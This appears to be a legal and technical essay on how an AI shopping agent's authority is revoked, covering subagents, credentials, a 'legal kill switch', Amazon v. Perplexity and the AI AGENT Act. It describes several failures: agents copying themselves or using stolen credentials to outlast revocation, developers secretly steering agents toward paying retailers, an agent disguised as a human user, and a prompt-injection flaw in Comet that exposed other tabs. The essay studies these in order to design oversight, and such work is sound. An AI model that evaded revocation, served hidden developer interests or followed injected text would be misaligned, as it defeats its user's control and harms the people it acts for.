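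An agent may pass part of a job to a subagent, who then works for the same principal. According to *Governing AI Agents*, a human agent can typically do this only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. Under § 3.15, the agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct.

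AI agents can create subagents. Kolt's example is AutoGPT, an early agent that could create others to help with a task. He also quotes a warning from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) that stopping an agent from causing more harm might require intervening on its subagents too. An agent could call copies of itself or train another agent, and each one may malfunction or come under attack. Chan and colleagues add that intervening may be difficult because, when they wrote, there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent. Without such methods, a company may not know that a subagent exists, and so cannot send it notice.

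This also makes the legal position less certain. Section 3.15 treats a subagent as an agent of both the principal and the agent who appointed the subagent. A human subagent who hasn't heard about the revocation might therefore still reasonably believe that the principal wants the work done. If so, even after the main agent learns of the revocation at 9:02, the subagent might keep actual authority until the news arrives there too.

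Derived credentials are one way to cut off subagents without finding each of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a subagent's credential depends on the credential of the agent that created it and can never permit more. A company's main agent with permission to spend $10,000 might give a subagent a credential to buy $2,000 worth of cardboard boxes. When the subagent places an order, the supplier's system checks that the whole chain of credentials is valid. If the company revokes the main agent's credential, every credential below it becomes invalid, including those of subagents the company doesn't know about.

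The method works only if the software that creates subagents also issues them derived credentials. If an agent copies itself in some other way, the copy has no derived credential for the company to cancel. Suppliers that use the system would refuse to deal with such a copy, but it could still buy from suppliers that don't. A copy might also present a stolen duplicate of the agent's credential, which would work until the supplier learned of the revocation or the credential expired.

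### When is a revocation complete?

Even if the company cancels every credential, another system may already have accepted some of the agent's work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation with a provider and queues a message for a remote program. The person in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has exited, but the remote program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

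Zhu and Wang therefore define revocation as complete when no system can accept another protected action, such as a payment, under the original grant of authority, and the records account for every relevant action that a system accepted before it began refusing such actions. They call this "root-scoped authorization quiescence", where the root is the original grant. Activity under other grants can continue. If Rosa and the café next door share a purchasing agent, Rosa's revocation should stop her orders but not the café's. An order that Rosa had authorised may go ahead only if the café's own permission is enough to support it and the system formally switches the order to that permission.

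The method starts with a "cut", an entry in a permanent ledger that retires the grant so that nobody can issue new authority under it. The ledger also fixes which systems the revocation has to cover and which messages are still in transit. Each provider then installs a "fence" at the point where it accepts actions, and then rejects anything that relies on the retired grant. The provider must issue a receipt for anything it accepted between the cut and the fence. Finally, a checker matches every message sent with a record of what happened to it. If a provider doesn't respond or can't install a fence, the result is "indeterminate", no matter how long the checker waits.

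Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases. In three of them, an action the agent had scheduled arrived late and still went through. Two of those runs used only a cancellation message, and one used a cut without a fence. In four runs with both a cut and a fence, the system rejected the late action, including after a restart and when a second process was using outdated information. All 17 cases came out as the designers had specified. The results from a separately written checker matched in every case, and the checker rejected all 44 records the researchers deliberately altered.

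These tests are good evidence that the fence, not the cancellation message, blocked the late actions. But they ran locally, with simulated purchases and no outside providers, so they do not show whether real suppliers and banks would install fences, or how quickly.

Completing a revocation in this sense also doesn't settle who pays. Suppose Birch accepts an order at 9:03 and installs its fence at 9:04. The method would correctly record the order as accepted before the fence. But the agent lost its actual authority at 9:02, so whether the company owes Birch money depends on whether Birch could reasonably believe at 9:03 that the agent still had authority.

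### A "legal kill switch"

Blycha and colleagues try to connect the legal and technical sides of revocation. Their proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would register every AI agent to an identified person or organisation and attach machine-readable legal documents that set out what the agent may do. A software gate, the "legal interlock", would check each action against those documents before the agent could carry it out.

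Their "legal kill switch" revokes an agent's authority when a specified event occurs. These events include an instruction from the principal, a finding of breach, the end of a contract, a ruling by a binding authority, an unauthorised update to what the agent has learned, and the agent copying itself without registration. A central system sends the revocation to the agent's gate, which refuses any further action within the system. The revocation also invalidates the credentials of the agent's subagents and goes to the gates of the businesses the agent deals with, which then refuse it too. A business that misses the message stops accepting the agent's credential when it expires.

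The proposal would also apply any notice period, or time to fix a breach, that the parties had agreed for a given trigger. That makes sense for an alleged breach. But if the software also delayed the principal's own instruction to stop, it would keep the agent working after its authority had ended, because Section 3.10 overrides any agreed delay.

Blycha and colleagues recognise that apparent authority can outlast revocation, citing § 3.11 and *Drew v. Nunn*. They suggest that a contract between the businesses could treat a revocation as notice from the moment the system records it. If Birch had signed such a contract, a revocation recorded at 9:00 would count as notice to Birch at 9:00, even if the message arrived at 9:03. This would protect the company by making Birch bear the risk of a delayed message, so Birch might reasonably ask for something in return.

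The system would record separately when the agent's legal authority ended and when the software stopped. If these happened at 9:00:00 and 9:00:04, a court could see whether an order fell within the four-second gap. Such a record would help settle disputes like the one in McNeilly, where the parties disagreed about whether the customer had received notice.

Blycha and colleagues also respond to Kolt's concern that stopping an important AI agent may cost too much. The system could narrow the agent's authority instead of revoking all of it. A supermarket chain might let its scheduling agent complete today's deliveries but bar it from hiring new hauliers. Hauliers who already deal with the agent would need to know about the change, because the agent might otherwise keep apparent authority to hire them.

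The authors disclose a commercial interest in the proposal. Most of them work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture, including one that expressly covers revocation. Three of them, including Blycha and Myint, also work for LexChip, which has applied for a patent on related hardware.

The proposal is also largely untested. Blycha and colleagues call its ability to prevent particular failures a "design claim" that still needs a formal specification and an account of the attacks it must withstand. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are under way, but there are no reported results yet. Blycha and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on how many businesses take part, since an agent that has lost its authority can still deal with a business that accepts unregistered agents.

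An entry in the registry also would not necessarily count as notice to businesses that have signed no contract about it. Blycha and colleagues say this depends on legislation. Without such a law, a company that revokes its AI agent's authority at 9:00 would still need to contact a supplier like Birch directly.

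## Who may withdraw an AI agent's permission?

Ben buys for the bicycle shop with Rosa's permission, and his authority usually ends because she revokes it. If Rosa assigns the task to an AI shopping agent instead, the agent also depends on a provider to run the model and on a platform, such as an online marketplace, to give it access. Rosa can stop the next purchase by withdrawing the task, the provider by no longer running the model, and the platform by blocking access to its systems.

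### What each party can withdraw

| Party | What the party can withdraw | What remains in force |
|---|---|---|
| User | Permission to act for her, and the use of her login and card | Her account on the platform, and orders already placed |
| Provider | The service that runs the model | The user's account on the platform, including any repeat orders the AI agent set up there |
| Platform | Entry to its systems, for the AI agent alone or for the user too | The user's permission, which the AI agent can still use with other sellers |

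Suppose Rosa's AI agent sets up a monthly delivery of inner tubes through her marketplace account. If the agent's provider then closes her account with that company, the tubes keep arriving because the marketplace repeats the order without the agent. If the marketplace blocks the agent instead, Rosa can still log in and cancel the delivery herself.

### Developers as shadow principals

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review, Lee (2025) calls the companies that develop AI agents "shadow principals". She argues that their influence over an agent's actions is persistent, extensive and hidden, though not complete, even while the agent is supposed to be acting for its user. In her view, agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such developers, but scholars should adapt it rather than abandon it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic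 Artificial Intelligence*, she proposes reworking existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to take account of developers.

The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The developer can do this through standing instructions that the user never sees.

That example suggests a limit on what Rosa can achieve by revoking permission. If she found that a supplier was paying Ben to favour its tyres, she could order him to stop and keep him on. She never gave the developer authority over her AI agent's choice of shop, so she has none to revoke. She can tell the agent to ignore the developer's partners, but the developer writes the standing instructions and can change them at any time. Her only sure remedy may be to stop using the agent.

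### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested what happens when a platform withdraws its permission but the user does not. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that when a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The browser runs on the user's computer.

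Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store, and repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string, a label that would have shown Amazon when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the Assistant. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Amazon alleged Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

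Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The federal act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It is a criminal statute, but a business can also sue under it if its losses reach $5,000 within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case proceeds. She had indicated that the decision was a close call, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon had also spent far more than $5,000 responding, partly on staff time for building tools to block Comet.

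Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to go to those friends through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The court held that after the letter, the users' permission was no longer enough. Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored that data on its servers.

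The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal and vacated it on August 4, 2026. The panel concluded that Amazon would probably lose because Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". The court therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems. Only the browser on the user's machine communicated with Amazon's servers, so the panel held that the user accessed them with the Assistant's help.

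Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the Assistant's actions. This is a fair point, since a user who types "buy me a tyre" does not choose each click. But the panel did not think that receiving screenshots and sending instructions alone amounted to entering Amazon's servers. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute against the government. If Perplexity were breaking the law, its users might be criminally liable for helping it.

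The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it, but did not overrule the decision. A platform's refusal may therefore still matter once a court finds that the provider is accessing the platform. The panel also left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the panel expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as in tort. The panel sent the case back to the district court.

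### Permission to enter is not authority to act

Amazon was withdrawing permission to enter its computers. It had never appointed the Assistant to act on its behalf, so it was not a principal and had granted no authority that it could revoke. The shopper had asked the Assistant to act for her.

The same distinction applies to people. If a tyre supplier bans Ben from its warehouse, he is still Rosa's buyer and can order from someone else. If he gets in anyway and the supplier sells him tyres, Rosa cannot use the ban as a reason not to pay, because she authorised the purchase.

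The case therefore does not show whether a platform can end an AI agent's authority. The Restatement's rules on revocation, including the principal's power to revoke despite a promise not to, do not apply to Amazon's refusal. *Power Ventures* is similar to those rules in one way, because Power's liability depended on its continuing after Facebook told it to stop. But Facebook told Power to stay off Facebook's computers, which did not end any user's request.

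### Wu's presumption

The August ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. Wu objects that this test will not last, because AI agents increasingly work from their providers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, uses its own virtual computer. Under the panel's reasoning, Rosa is the one accessing the marketplace if she buys a wheel through an agent in her own browser, but the provider might be the one accessing it if she gives the same instruction to an agent on a remote machine.

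Wu would instead ask whose task the agent is carrying out. If it is the user's, courts should presume that the provider inherits the user's authorisation to enter the site. The platform could overcome this presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own ends. For example, a provider that used Rosa's login to collect prices for its own business would lose the presumption for that access.

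Wu's argument rests partly on agency law. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that giving someone an account gives rights to her and to her agents, though an agent's rights cover only the task she has delegated. Wu takes the exception from the same body of law, since an agent who uses the principal's property for his own project acts outside his authority. He also relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. Department policy forbade this, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Wu thinks a ban on a particular shopping tool is similar, since the user is allowed to access the platform, which objects only to how she does so.

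The comparison helps but does not settle the matter. The sergeant was using his own access, whereas Amazon objected to another company's software. Wu acknowledges that *Van Buren* left open whether limits on access include contracts and policies or only technical barriers. He argues that Amazon's technical block was really a contractual restriction written in code, because it targeted the software while the shopper's login stayed valid. A court could just as easily call it a technical barrier.

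Wu's presumption would also explain *Power Ventures* fairly well. Power's messages advertised Power, so a court could find that the company was pursuing its own ends even though users had agreed to send the messages. Cases where both sides benefit would be harder. If Rosa asks for a cheap wheel and her agent enters a marketplace that pays the agent's provider a commission, the visit benefits both Rosa and the provider. Under Wu's test, the question is whether the provider's use of the session went beyond what her request needed. The commission alone might not show that, but passing over a cheaper wheel elsewhere might. The marketplace would struggle to prove this because it never sees what Rosa asked for. Wu replies that the marketplace can examine the agent's requests to its servers and get the rest through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit.

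The presumption would also give Rosa's own revocation more effect. If the provider's right to enter comes from her, it should end when she withdraws her permission and the provider knows she has. If the provider's agent kept logging in after that, the provider could no longer claim to be acting for her, even if her password still worked. Wu does not say this explicitly, but it follows from basing the provider's access on the user's.

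### The case for a platform veto

A platform has good reasons to want to decide which software enters its systems, because it stores its customers' data and must deal with much of the trouble when something goes wrong. Search Engine Journal reports that the browser company Brave found a vulnerability in Comet that let attackers read data in a user's other open tabs. Attackers could exploit it by prompt injection, which is planting text that an AI model wrongly treats as instructions. Amazon cited Comet's security weaknesses in its complaint, and a shopper who gives the Assistant permission may not know about them.

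Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, asks why the law should not support Amazon's clearly expressed preference. He says website operators need the power to fend off hostile attacks, but will also claim more power than they should.

Wu objects mainly to the penalty. If platforms could enforce a veto through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, any of them could expose an AI company to liability under a criminal statute simply by objecting. He notes that Amazon runs its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. If every platform had such a veto, those retailers could use it against Amazon's agent. He prefers contracts, technical blocks and negotiated access, and points out that Shopify and others already let AI agents buy through systems built for the purpose.

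The August ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit the Assistant, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. According to Wu, those terms already allow Amazon to close the accounts of users who direct AI agents in ways that breach them, although nothing in the record suggests that Amazon had done so to anyone using the Assistant. But Goldman warns that people could accidentally face serious legal exposure if they had to check their permission before visiting every site.

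A narrower veto for platforms seems easier to defend. A platform that finds an agent leaking customers' passwords should be able to shut it out at once, whatever the customers want. The argument for a veto is much weaker if the platform objects only because the agent ignores its advertisements.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would limit the platform's veto and require every covered agent's permission to be revocable. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

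The introduced bill builds on a June discussion draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and may differ from it in detail. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Users of these platforms could appoint a "custodial user agent", which is software they expressly authorise to act for them in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency.

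Within 180 days of enactment, the FTC would have to make rules giving users an easy way to revoke an agent's permission, including a way to pass the revocation promptly to the platform. In the same period, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop technical standards for communicating revocations and carrying them out in real time. An agent could not pass its authority to another company's AI system without the user's specific agreement, which the user would also have to be able to revoke.

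The draft also lists three grounds on which a platform may revoke or deny an agent's access:

- The provider has failed to register.
- The agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.
- A customer has revoked her written consent.

Under the third ground, the platform "may" act, so that provision alone would not force a marketplace to shut out Rosa's agent after she revoked its permission. The FTC's rules would need to add that requirement. Read literally, the third ground might also let a platform ban an agent for everybody because one customer had revoked permission. The ban is probably better read as covering only that customer, since the draft defines an agent by reference to the user who authorised it.

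Platforms could also refuse agents that fail reasonable security and privacy standards. They would have to report each refusal to the FTC, explain it to the provider and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The platform could keep the agent locked out during that time, and the provider could appeal to the FTC. This is close to the narrower veto, because it lets a platform act quickly on a security problem but requires it to justify the refusal afterwards. The FTC could also deregister a provider that broke its duties, which would end the provider's right to use the platforms' interfaces even if its customers still wanted its agent.

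The draft might help with the hidden influence that concerns Lee. It forbids an agent to act in ways that benefit "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This wording may miss the most obvious case, a commission, because a commission benefits the provider rather than the software. A separate ban on acting against the user's reasonable expectations would probably cover commissions.

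The bill would not by itself have settled the Perplexity dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill has agents enter a platform through a separate "door" and does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. The Assistant works in the second way, so Perplexity might have to rebuild it to benefit from the bill.

The bill also does not settle who pays for a purchase made after the user revokes permission. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it does not cover when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. If a court applied the rule on lingering apparent authority, Rosa would probably still have to pay for a wheel that her agent ordered after she revoked permission but before the marketplace heard about it.
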